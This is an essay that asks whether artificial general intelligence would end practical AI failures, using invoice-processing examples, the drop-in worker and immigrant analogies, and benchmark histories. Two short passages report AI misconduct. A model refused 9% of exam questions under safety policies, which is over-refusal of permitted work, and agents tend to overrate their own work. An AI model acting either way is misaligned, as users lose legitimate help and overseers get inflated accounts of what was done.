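# Would Artificial General Intelligence Make Today's AI Failures Disappear?

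## What counts as a failure of today's AI, and what AGI would change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most or all of the work a competent person can do. Today's systems pass hard exams but still fail at practical jobs. They misread documents, lose track of long tasks, or stop because they can't access a company's software. Whether AGI would end these failures depends on what causes them and on what "AGI" means, since people use the term for quite different things.

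Many people expect AGI to make today's AI failures disappear. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *From GPT-4 to AGI*, written about a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, compares that model to a clever new employee five minutes after arrival. The raw ability is mostly there, but the newcomer has read none of the company's documents and talked to none of the team. Aschenbrenner expects that giving the model that background, time to think through long projects and the use of a computer would produce a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a firm and learns the job as a human remote hire would. Such a worker would need far less of the tedious workflow rebuilding that weaker models require before they become useful. If that is right, today's failures are mostly signs of immaturity, and much of the current effort to work around them will prove unnecessary.

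*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay that followed the release of OpenAI's model o3 in 2025, takes the opposite view. It distinguishes capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the surroundings, and argues that people decide how much power a system gets. For example, large experiments on patients need society's permission, and if society refuses it to AI systems, no gain in ability will make one a medical researcher. The essay expects similar bottlenecks in virtually every job. People must also build the products, train the staff, reorganise the firms and write the laws, which took decades with electricity and computing. Some of the essay's examples have aged, such as its remark that nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel, but its argument depends instead on the surroundings and on how much "enveloping" would still be necessary.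 Enveloping is the philosopher Luciano Floridi's term for reshaping an environment so that a machine can work in it despite its limits.

### An older version of the dispute

People have hoped since at least the 1980s that a more general intelligence would fix AI's practical failures. The successful AI programs of that time were expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge of one field as a set of rules. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) argued in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that these programs lacked common sense. He called them "brittle" because they were hard to extend past the scope their designers had in mind and usually failed to detect when a problem was beyond their limits.

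His main example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts in bacterial disease. But if a doctor reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then.

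Hospitals had not put MYCIN into routine use, and when McCarthy asked specialists whether it was fit to sell, their answers varied. Some said yes, if someone could keep its database current. MYCIN had no information about the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, for example, because doctors came to understand it only after the program was finished. Others said MYCIN was far from usable outside experiments because it could not recognize its own limitations. Keeping a database current is work that people do around a program, while failing to recognize its own limitations is a defect inside it, so specialists were already giving both of today's explanations. McCarthy's own claims were more cautious than the hope he helped to start. Answering questions on the lecture, he said that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense and that it was not clear MYCIN needed any of its own.

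### Broad systems that still fall short

MYCIN was narrow in the ordinary sense that it could do only one thing. Today's models are not obviously narrow, since they can attempt almost anything that a person does with text or a computer. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, credits the researcher Ben Goertzel with introducing "AGI" around 2007 as a contrast to "narrow" AI, such as a program that only plays chess. But generality is separate from skill. George Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that such models already deserved the name AGI.

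A "narrow AI failure" therefore has to mean a failure, in practical use, of any system short of AGI, however broad its abilities. Unlike a chess program, a modern model can try to process an invoice, and the question is why it sometimes fails.

### Three ways to define AGI

More evidence about what models can do will not settle how to define AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a 2023 dispute over a research team's claim to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence. *AGI is not a milestone* sorts definitions by whether they refer to a system's effect on the world, its inner workings, or its behaviour in controlled tests. There are other ways to sort them, but this one matters most for practical failures, because whether AGI would make those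 failures disappear depends on which kind of definition is used.

The best-known definition of AGI by its effects is in OpenAI's charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Taken literally, a system without access to a company's records does not count as AGI until someone gives it access, because it does not outperform the clerk who has them. By the time any system meets the definition, the failures that kept AI from doing most paid work must be gone. The expectation that AGI would end those failures is therefore true by definition, which leaves open whether better models removed them or thousands of firms reorganized their work around AI. *AGI is not a milestone* objects on similar grounds that the charter describes a state of the world, and that testing a system for it in a laboratory is a category error.

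Profit is a more unusual measure of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Simon Willison, 2026) follows a contract under which Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. According to documents reported in 2024, the two companies had tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. They later added an expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI, and the clause seems to have lapsed in April 2026. A model could generate that much profit and still make mistakes on invoices, provided enough customers paid for other things.

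Definitions of AGI based on inner workings require a system to understand causes, reason, plan and pick up new skills as people do. Joscha Bach, a researcher Musser interviewed, holds that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less. Nobody has a good way to observe these qualities directly, and machines have repeatedly passed behavioural tests meant to detect them, such as the Turing test, without having them. A system that did have them would presumably stop making mistakes that come from not understanding the job, but it could still lack a password it needed, as a person can.

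The last option is to define AGI by a test. The most detailed attempt, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten broad abilities taken from a standard psychological theory of human ability, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5's results were very uneven, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, an ability that most jobs use daily. Hendrycks and colleagues state that the score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion (the spread of a technology through firms and society), so even a score of 100% would not settle whether practical failures would disappear.

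The choice became a current issue on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to judge whether Astra qualified, Ina Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted by M.G. Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. We cannot infer anything about failures on the job from that description.

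For the question to have an answer that someone could discover, AGI must be defined by what a system can do, without assuming that the world has already adapted to it. "Able to do most or all of the work a competent person can do" meets that condition if "able" means able when given the records, tools and permissions that the person would have.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company pays its suppliers through an AI agent, a system that takes actions over many steps to reach a goal. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order, which records what the company agreed to buy, and the goods receipt, which records what arrived. It pays if all three match. Accountants call this three-way matching, and *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test for general-purpose agents, includes a version with six invoices. The agent must post only the invoices that match in full and list every discrepancy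 in the others. One variant sets a trap by adding a correction for rejected units to a goods receipt during the task, so that an invoice no longer matches. In another, the software displays "submitted", but the agent has to check the ledger to see what actually happened.

Four payments go wrong at the imaginary company. On the first invoice, the total is smudged and the agent reads 1,300 as 1,800. The cause is a lack of *ability*, since a better model would read the figure correctly and nothing else in the company would have to change. The traps in *AGIBenchmark* also test ability, because the agent has every record it needs and only has to notice them.

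The purchase order for the next invoice is in another department's system, which the agent cannot open. This is a failure of *access*. *Automated Invoice Data Extraction* (2025) lists difficulty connecting to a firm's existing accounting and planning software as one obstacle to automated invoice processing, alongside the wide variety of invoice layouts. More capability helps with some of this. According to Carl Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), Astra is designed to work through browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, so developers need not build a special connection for every application. But the agent would still need an account on the other department's system.

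The third invoice is a problem because the supplier always bills for delivery separately, and the company holds the first bill until the second arrives. One clerk remembers this, but nobody wrote it down. The cause is *unwritten knowledge*. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build working agents, deliberately reproduces this problem. Its invoice task has 60 scored invoices but doesn't give the rule for flagging them. The available examples omit several types of fault, so the builder has to get the rule from the person who wants the work done.

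Written knowledge can fail in a similar way when it goes stale. *TRACE* (2026) describes an agent handling a $45,000 invoice under a written procedure that allowed standard processing below $50,000. Company policy had since changed to require a procurement department review above $25,000, but nobody had updated the procedure, and the agent missed the review. The agent also ignored a field in the supplier's record that marked it as requiring procurement review, because the procedure did not mention that field. Real failures often have more than one cause, and in this case fixing either one might have been enough.

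The agent makes no mistakes with the last invoice. The amounts match, the supplier is genuine, and the payment is due. But the invoice remains unpaid because nobody at the company is allowed to let software release the money. The cause of this failure is *authority*.

### Would a new employee fail too?

To help tell these causes apart, we can ask whether a competent new employee with the same access and powers would also fail. If the employee would succeed, the agent lacks some ability that people have, and AGI would by definition supply it. Otherwise, matching human ability would not fix the failure.

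An employee would probably read the smudged total or ring the supplier. If the smudge is so bad that nobody could read it, the problem is the document. Without an account on the other department's system, the employee would be as stuck as the agent, and so would a new clerk with no right to sign off payments. The delivery rule is harder to classify because the answer changes with time. The employee would break it on the first day, but a month later someone would have complained and the employee would remember. The comparison therefore needs to be made both on the first day and after a month. An agent that still breaks the rule after a month of corrections falls short of the employee because it does not learn on the job, meaning that it does not gain lasting skill from experience and feedback.

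Andrew Ng proposes a similar test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). An AI and a skilled professional each get a computer with internet access and ordinary software, and a judge designs several days of work for them, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls with continuing feedback. The AI passes if it does the job as well as the professional. Because both get the same equipment and instruction, the result is some evidence of ability but very little evidence of whether a real call centre would have provided either. The new-employee question is instead whether a person would also have failed where an AI failed in a real workplace.

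The test has weaknesses. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to every "human-level" standard because people differ enormously in skill, education and access to tools, which leaves no fixed point of comparison. Naming the job partly answers this, since the relevant person is whoever the company would actually hire for its accounts department, but borderline cases will remain. A more serious limit is that the test only covers ability up to the human level. A much stronger system might work out the delivery rule from ten years of payment records that no new clerk would have the patience to read. If the employee fails too, human-level ability is not enough, but greater capability might be.

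The phrase "the same access and powers" also leaves out the work of granting them. A company usually gives a new clerk a login and a spending limit in the first week, through routines it set up long ago for people. For an equally able machine, somebody may have to create those routines first, and may decide not to.

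## The argument that a general intelligence could simply be put to work

People who expect AGI to end today's failures mostly think that companies could bring it in with little extra work. Companies hire new people all the time without redesigning themselves for each one, and proponents see no reason why an equally able machine should be different. Leopold Aschenbrenner reaches this view by looking at what current models lack. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares AGI with immigrants, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares it with new hires.

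### Aschenbrenner's three gaps

*From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, relies on the fact that developers had often made a model much more useful without building a better underlying model. He calls this "unhobbling". For example, anyone who had to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that came to mind would do badly, and language models worked like that until researchers got them to write out their steps. When METR, which evaluates AI models, tested versions of GPT-4 on a set of agent tasks, the base model scored 5%, the version OpenAI first released scored 20%, and later versions with better training and tools scored nearly 40%.

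If GPT-4 had so much unused ability, its failures at ordinary jobs might have had fairly simple causes. Aschenbrenner names a lack of context as one. The model knows nothing about the company, like a new employee five minutes after arriving, but that employee is quite useful a month later. Aschenbrenner suggests that developers could supply the missing context by having the model take in a very large amount of text at once, including the company's documents and past conversations.

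The model also lacks *time to think*. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Aschenbrenner treats each token as a word of inner monologue. He estimates that GPT-4 could use only a few hundred tokens before it lost track of its reasoning, equivalent to a person thinking for a few minutes. Millions of tokens would be equivalent to several months of work. To use that many well, a model would have to plan and catch its own mistakes, and he thinks a little more training might be enough to teach it that.

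Finally, the model could not *use a computer*. ChatGPT in 2024 was like a person in a sealed box whom others could only text. Aschenbrenner expected that models would soon join video calls, send emails, read shared documents and work in a company's own applications. A system with all three gaps closed would be the drop-in remote worker, and he thinks it might need a base model only somewhat better than GPT-4.

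Aschenbrenner also predicts that the value AI produces will jump even if the models improve smoothly, an effect he compares to a sonic boom. Suppose a company needs three years to fit this year's model into its accounts department, because it has to change its procedures and connect its software. If the drop-in worker arrives after two years, the company will not yet have got much out of the weaker model, but it can use the new one almost straight away. The jump occurs if this happens across the economy.

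The jump requires models to improve faster than companies can adapt to them, which is plausible given how slowly large companies change. It also requires the drop-in worker to be much easier to fit in than its predecessors. Aschenbrenner gives almost no argument for this beyond the comparison with a new hire, so the prediction depends on whether that comparison holds.

Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", but he was talking about jobs that can be done remotely, and he allowed that robotics might take longer. He accepted that regulation or social choices could easily slow things down in medicine and law. He also thought unhobbling might stall, leaving the world with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers.

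### Which gaps have narrowed

By late 2026, models had improved most clearly at using a computer. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months. He still thought that models needed to use computers more reliably, and that this was one of the things holding back deployment.

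Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points out that AI companies pay for practice environments in which models rehearse particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might need. If models learn mainly what someone has prepared for them, they could do very well on common software and still get stuck on an unusual in-house program. Amodei replied that this practice is meant to produce general skill. Early language models handled unfamiliar kinds of text badly until developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet, and he expects training on a broad range of tasks to have a similar effect. Finding out who is right would require testing models on software they weren't trained to use.

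Models can also work for much longer than they could in 2024. One relevant test, the Remote Labor Index, gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The 240 projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An agent's score is the share of projects it completes to the standard a client would expect from a paid professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1% according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. The newer models also had better software around them, so part of the gain may be what Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling.

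Fable 5 still failed about five projects in six, and these freelance projects are easier to hand over than most jobs because the client has already decided what they want and gathered the materials. A new employee often spends the first month finding out what the job is. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the tasks in this test and two similar ones are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even a very high score therefore wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

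The lack of context has improved least. Aschenbrenner hoped that very long inputs would solve it, and his essay already mentions a model that could take in a million tokens or more. Over a year and a half later, Amodei was still talking about a million tokens, which he said could be equivalent to days of human learning. He called longer inputs an engineering problem. Patel replied that people find models get worse at using very long inputs. That same month, the former OpenAI engineer Shyamal Anadkat told Fortune (2026) that memory in many agents was "either nonexistent or fragile".

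Patel's example is video editing, where his editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. A language model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but he can't teach it to get better over time as he would an employee. Amodei answered that programmers rarely complain about this, because a coding agent can read the whole codebase at once and learn what would take a new engineer months. Patel thinks programming is unusual because so much of its context is written down. Amodei was also more optimistic about other jobs, and thought there was a good chance that AI companies would solve learning on the job within a year or two. Patel had guessed in December that human-level learning of this kind might take another five to ten years.

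Some people doubt that "unhobbling" is the right word. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, Patel put Aschenbrenner's view to Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, two founders of a company that aims to automate all work, and they disagreed that the missing pieces were small fixes. Besiroglu pointed out that someone could have called AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games, a small AGI that only needed text and context, but adding those would not have worked. Patel objected that turning a language model into a chatbot had taken perhaps 1% more computing power, and that adding reasoning had taken little more. Besiroglu replied that this only looks easy in hindsight, since anyone trying to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have needed years of other inventions first.

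Erdil gave the example of Anthropic's Claude playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude got stuck in a place called Mount Moon for 48 hours, even though it could probably explain how to get out, because the internet is full of material about the game. Erdil expected that AI would not be able to do everything people can do remotely until about 2045.

The evidence since then favours Aschenbrenner on computer use and time to think, where models improved a great deal within about two years, but it favours the critics on context. The freelance market does not yet look full of drop-in workers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. That fits a period when people are still working out how to use weaker models, although it doesn't rule out a jump in value later.

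### Immigrants and new hires

Byrnes thinks many people make the wrong comparison when they expect AI to spread slowly because earlier technologies did. In a passage that Patel quotes, Byrnes asks how "highly-skilled, experienced, and entrepreneurial" immigrants manage to join an economy immediately, and adds that AGI will be able to do whatever they do.

The idea is that a technology such as the electric motor could not look for its own uses, so engineers had to work out where to put it and rebuild factories around it. A skilled immigrant, by contrast, looks for work, notices what a business needs, learns its software and asks when something is unclear, without anyone designing a special workflow for her. If AGI has the same abilities, the history of electric motors is a poor guide to how fast it will spread, and the history of migration is a much better one.

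Patel goes further and argues that AGI would be easier to take on than a person. It could read a company's entire message history and shared files in minutes, and pick up whatever skills the company's other AI workers had already learned. The company would also avoid much of the risk of hiring, which Patel compares to a "lemons market", where buyers can't easily tell good products from bad ones. An employer may find out too late that a new hire is no good, but once it has checked an AI model, it can start as many copies as it likes. Patel told Amodei that employers pay people more than $50 trillion in wages despite the trouble of hiring them.

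Patel also infers from slow adoption that today's models aren't capable enough. A capable AI would be easy to take on, he argues, yet companies still haven't put AI to work widely. He calls slow diffusion a "cope", meaning an excuse for models that can't do the job. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he similarly argues that the largest American companies hold back because it is hard to get humanlike work out of the models, not because their managers resist change.

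Reasoning backwards in this way shows at most that today's models are not AGI, which Amodei readily accepted in their interview. It can't show that ability is the only thing missing. A company might hold back both because the model is unreliable and because its lawyers haven't approved it, and a better model would still need their approval.

The reasoning that all three writers share looks something like this:

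1. An AGI could do whatever a competent person can do in a job that needs only a computer.
2. Companies take on competent people, including newcomers from abroad, quickly and without rebuilding themselves.
3. Taking on an AGI would require nothing more than taking on a person does.
4. So companies could put an AGI to work quickly and without rebuilding themselves, and the failures that keep AI out of such jobs would disappear.

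### Does "as able as a person" assume the conclusion?

Some definitions of AGI can make this argument circular. Patel describes AGI as something able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely, but it is unclear whether a system would still count as able to automate a hospital job if the hospital's rules stopped it from doing that job. If it wouldn't, then AGI has by definition already overcome every obstacle. Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs has the same problem, because his friends already have accounts, managers and a place in the organization.

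Economic models can build in the same assumption. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. That assumption is sensible for a study of long-run growth and wages, but the result is not evidence that practical obstacles will go away.

Judging a system's ability by how well it would work with the records, tools and permissions a person would have avoids circular reasoning. However, the premise then means only that the system would do good work once somebody gave it that access, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether giving it access is as easy as hiring a person.

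Even then, the system must learn on the job as a new employee does. Patel agrees, and this is one reason he did not think AGI was imminent. A company could still cite exam results to claim that it had built AGI, but the argument would not apply to that system.

Under many definitions, an AGI would also need to do only *most* of the work. Erdil points out that people tend to think of a job as its most obvious task. Travel agents book flights and hotels, for example, but in his view that is not most of what they do. If an AI could do 90% of a travel agent's work, someone would still have to do the other 10% and pass work back and forth with the AI. The agency would need to reorganize the job, and a drop-in worker is valuable because it would spare companies from doing that.

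Defenders can answer that they mean the strong version, a system that does everything in the job and learns as a person does. They don't need to show that such a system exists today, and human workers prove that those abilities are possible. That answer is fair as long as nobody then applies the argument to a weaker system with the same name.

### Do skilled newcomers fit in at once?

Byrnes picks the immigrants who are most likely to do well, but economists have found that immigrants in general often need years to catch up. Using the 1970 American census, Barry Chiswick found in *The Effect of Americanization on the Earnings of Foreign-born Men* (1978) that immigrant men at first earned less than similar men born in the United States, but caught up after 10 to 15 years and then overtook them. George Borjas argued in *Assimilation, Changes in Cohort Quality, and the Earnings of Immigrants*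 (1985) that Chiswick had overestimated their progress by comparing recent arrivals with people who came decades earlier and might have done better from the start. When Borjas followed the same groups from one census to the next, most of them gained ground more slowly than Chiswick's method implied.

Rachel Friedberg's *You Can't Take It with You?* (2000) is closer to Byrnes's point because it looks at skills. Friedberg found that employers in Israel paid less for schooling and work experience acquired abroad than for the same amount acquired in Israel. This difference explained the whole earnings gap between immigrants and comparable natives. So a person's skills can be real and still earn less in a new country.

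The implications for AGI depend on the reason. If employers can't judge a foreign degree, a company could instead test an AGI in a trial. If the skills don't suit local conditions, reading the company's files would help an AGI with whatever someone has written down, though Patel thinks people underrate how many skills are specific to one company. Defenders can also say that low pay doesn't mean someone is unable to work. Many immigrants start a job within weeks, and some earn less mainly because they are still learning the language, which an AI model already knows. The studies are evidence against the word "immediately", but they don't undermine most of Byrnes's comparison.

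A bigger problem is that immigrants join an economy already set up for human beings. A newcomer has a name, a date of birth and a passport. She can open a bank account, sign an employment contract and pay tax, and if she steals from her employer, the police can arrest her. Her employer relies on all this without thinking about it. Because no government created these institutions for her in particular, she seems to have needed no special arrangements.

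Even with these advantages, ability is sometimes not enough. A surgeon who moves to the United States after twenty years of practice usually can't operate until she has passed American exams and, in most cases, repeated years of supervised training. An engineer there on an H-1B visa who loses a job, however skilled, generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Defenders can treat these as special cases, since most office jobs require no licence and software doesn't need a visa. But an employer still needs someone to be accountable for what the software does.

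### Is an AGI easier to take on than a person?

Amodei rejected Patel's view that slow diffusion is just an excuse. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which a developer can set up very easily. He sees no reason why developers at a large company should start using it later than those at a start-up, but they do, often by many months. The large company has to get the product through legal review, security and compliance, and then provide it to everyone. Its leaders have to decide it is worth perhaps $50 million and explain to people two levels below them how 3,000 developers will start using it.

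This is useful evidence because both kinds of company can buy the same product, so the AI's ability can't explain why one starts later. It is only one seller's account, though, and Claude Code is a tool for developers, not a replacement for them. Amodei also said that many large companies were taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing process because the product was so productive, so better AI does seem to shorten the delay. He still expected some delay even with AGI, which he thinks will spread faster than any earlier technology but "not infinitely fast". Patel was willing to accept a slight slowdown.

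The advantages Patel describes also come with conditions. An AGI could read all of a company's files in minutes only if the company let it, and companies don't show a new clerk everyone's salary and legal correspondence. Giving the AGI the same access as the clerk would remove some of its advantage, while giving it more would require a decision the company never had to make about the clerk. Sharing skills between copies is fairly simple inside one company, but a model that learned its job there may also have picked up the company's secrets, so a competitor can't simply use a copy.

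Checking a model once also saves less work than it seems to. Good work in accounts doesn't show that the model would be good at negotiating with suppliers, and the company may have to check again when the developer releases a new version. Any fault the check misses will be in every copy, so a thousand copies could make the same mistake on the same day. A sensible company might therefore check the first copy much more thoroughly than it checks any job applicant, since a careless clerk can damage just one set of accounts. Someone also has to manage the copies, and Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic saw human attention as the bottleneck when people look after many agents.

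Defenders could reply that an AGI doesn't need a legal identity. A cleaning company signs the contract, carries the insurance and is liable for any damage, whichever cleaner it sends. An AI company could do the same and sell finished work. This should work well for an animation or a building plan, but it works less well for paying invoices, because the worker has to work in the client's systems and spend the client's money.

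The better reply is that a company would have to do most of the extra work only once. It needs to decide what accounts an AI worker gets, how much it can spend and who is responsible for it, but after that the thousandth copy costs almost nothing to add, whereas the company pays to recruit and train each person. Some defenders add that an AGI could do much of the extra work itself. If an AGI were as able as a good employee, many companies would presumably find the work worthwhile. But defenders who argue this way have given up the premise that an AGI requires nothing more than a person does. They are now claiming that the extra work would be worth it, and whether that is true depends on how much a particular company would save and how much damage a mistake could do there.

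## Which failures better models have fixed, and which remain

Critics have published language models' mistakes for years, so we can check which have been fixed. Some disappeared when developers released a better model, and others when developers gave the model a tool, such as a search engine, a calculator or a way to run code. The rest remain in late 2026. People on both sides of the AGI debate cite this record, partly because they disagree about how to count the mistakes that a tool fixed.

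### Mistakes that a better model fixed

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has collected many of these mistakes. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), he gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the beginnings of simple stories to continue. In one, six frogs sat on a log, two left and three more joined. GPT-2 gave the new total as seventeen. Later that year, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested its successor in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. GPT-3 added "You are now dead" to a story in which a thirsty person with a cold mixes a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it.

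In *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander tested GPT-3 on Marcus's GPT-2 examples, and it got most of them right. GPT-3 was much larger than GPT-2 but had the same basic design, with no calculator or search engine. Today's models answer questions like these easily.

Marcus replied in *What Does It Mean When an AI Fails?* (2022) that fixing particular examples proves little. OpenAI could have trained later models on examples that critics had published, and new mistakes of the same kind were easy to find. A fair test therefore needs problems whose answers the model can't have seen.

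In 2022, Marcus listed five things he doubted AI would manage by 2029. One was translating proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that the new model had done this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. According to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), it took a system of about 1,000 agents. Marcus had asked for a system that could translate any proof, and this is only one, but it is famously long and difficult, and a model could not have learned to translate it by reading his article.

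Researchers who build tests have also been too pessimistic. When MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, came out in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of them. Its creators wrote that larger models alone would not be a practical way to get much further. The best score was 50% a year later and over 90% by 2024, according to *From GPT-4 to AGI*.

Humanity's Last Exam was an attempt at a longer-lasting test. Long Phan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists around the world for very hard questions and kept 2,500, in subjects from mathematics to ancient languages. Each has a short answer that a computer can mark. A question qualified only if leading models of the time got it wrong. The best model in their paper scored 8%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools.

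The entry rule explains much of the low starting point, since the exam included only questions that models had failed, but it doesn't explain the rise in scores since then. The exam's makers have since released a refined set of 1,000 questions, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis found in October 2026 that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. But the exam measures whether a model can answer closed questions that experts have already answered, and few jobs consist of questions with one short answer. Phan and colleagues warned that a high score would not by itself be a sign of AGI.

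*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5, an earlier model, scored 53% on the exam in mid-2026 even though it refused 9% of the questions. The refusals came from Anthropic's safety policies, so a more capable Fable would lose the same marks unless Anthropic changed those policies.

The forecasting platform Metaculus tests professional forecasters and AI bots on events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't leak. Each forecaster gives probabilities for the possible outcomes. Once the outcome is known, Metaculus compares two forecasters by dividing the probability one gave to that outcome by the probability the other gave, then multiplying the natural logarithm of the result by 100. If the professionals gave the outcome 60% and the bots gave it 50%, the professionals lead by 100 × ln(60/50), or about 18 points.

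In spring 2025, a team of professional forecasters led a team of the best bots by 20 points per question. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the lead was 0.26 points on questions from May to August 2026, with ten forecasters on each team. That is a statistical tie, roughly the difference between forecasting 50% and 50.1%. The gap was already about that small in spring 2026.

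This is probably the best evidence that better models remove failures without help. The bots could already search for news in 2025, so search can't account for the change. People also improved the software around the models, but Metaculus had concluded from its 2025 results that the choice of model mattered much more. Still, Metaculus writes each question precisely and sets the date it will be settled, whereas a manager who wants to know whether a supplier is in trouble first has to work out what to ask.

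### Mistakes that a tool fixed

Language models used to be bad at arithmetic with large numbers. In *PAL: Program-aided Language Models* (2022), Luyu Gao and colleagues had a model solve word problems by writing short programs, which an ordinary computer then ran. When they put much larger numbers into some school maths problems, the model solved about 23% by reasoning in words and about 61% by writing programs. They used the same model both times, so the improvement came from having somewhere to run the code.

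Search engines fixed mistakes caused by missing information. Without search, a model has no way to know who won an election held after its training ended, and greater intelligence doesn't help much. By contrast, a better model could eventually have learned to do arithmetic unaided, but using a tool fixed those errors sooner.

The two sides disagree about what these fixes show. *From GPT-4 to AGI* counts tools as a form of "unhobbling", so it credits the fix to the model. A good argument for this is that the model has to recognize that it needs the tool, write a correct program and interpret the result. GPT-2 would have gained almost nothing from a calculator. People also don't consider accountants less capable for using spreadsheets.

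People who emphasize the model's surroundings can point out that the model did not find these tools itself. Someone had to build the search index, connect the model to it, allow the model to use it and pay for each search. The failure went away only after people did this work. On this view, tools are an early and easy example of arranging the world so that a machine can work in it.

I don't expect more examples to settle this, because good results require both a calculator and a model that can use it. It helps to change one thing at a time, as Gao and colleagues did.

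Published scores often mix gains from better models with gains from better working conditions. For example, the best score on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, rose from 4.17% to 15.8% in the July 2026 results, but the Center for AI Safety had changed the working conditions as well as the models. Each agent got a computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics chip if needed. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back for corrections. The Center found that this critic improved the results, because agents tend to overrate their own work.

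Two of the July results are easier to compare. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%, both using Anthropic's coding agent with the same kind of computer and critic. Most of that difference probably comes from the model, though Fable also had a larger budget, $150 per project compared with $50 for Opus. The Center attributes the larger budget to Fable's higher price per token.

For a company deciding what to expect from AGI, who has to set up the tools may matter more. A developer can build web search once and offer it to every customer, but a connection to one firm's purchase records helps only that firm. The tools that fixed the best-known mistakes were mostly the kind developers build once, so their success is weak evidence that the remaining ones will be as easy to set up.

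### Mistakes that are still here

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on the practical details of voting. NPR (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

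A new volunteer on a voters' helpline would look up the answer on the election office's website, so by the new-employee test these failures are the AI's own. But they don't look like failures of intelligence. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, did worst of the three, even though the company makes some of the strongest models in the world. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, although the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. Both replies are about how a company sets up its product. A better model might suspect sooner that its information is out of date, but a chatbot can also avoid outdated answers by checking an official source every time someone asks about voting.

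Reading an analogue clock is a clearer case of missing ability, because the picture contains everything the model needs. ClockBench tests this with 720 questions about 180 clock designs, some with Roman numerals, black dials or no second hand. In the first results, from 2025, the best model was right 13.3% of the time and people 89.1%, according to The Decoder. The best score on a later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, was 39.4%. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the best score was 50.6% by April 2026, against 90.1% for people.

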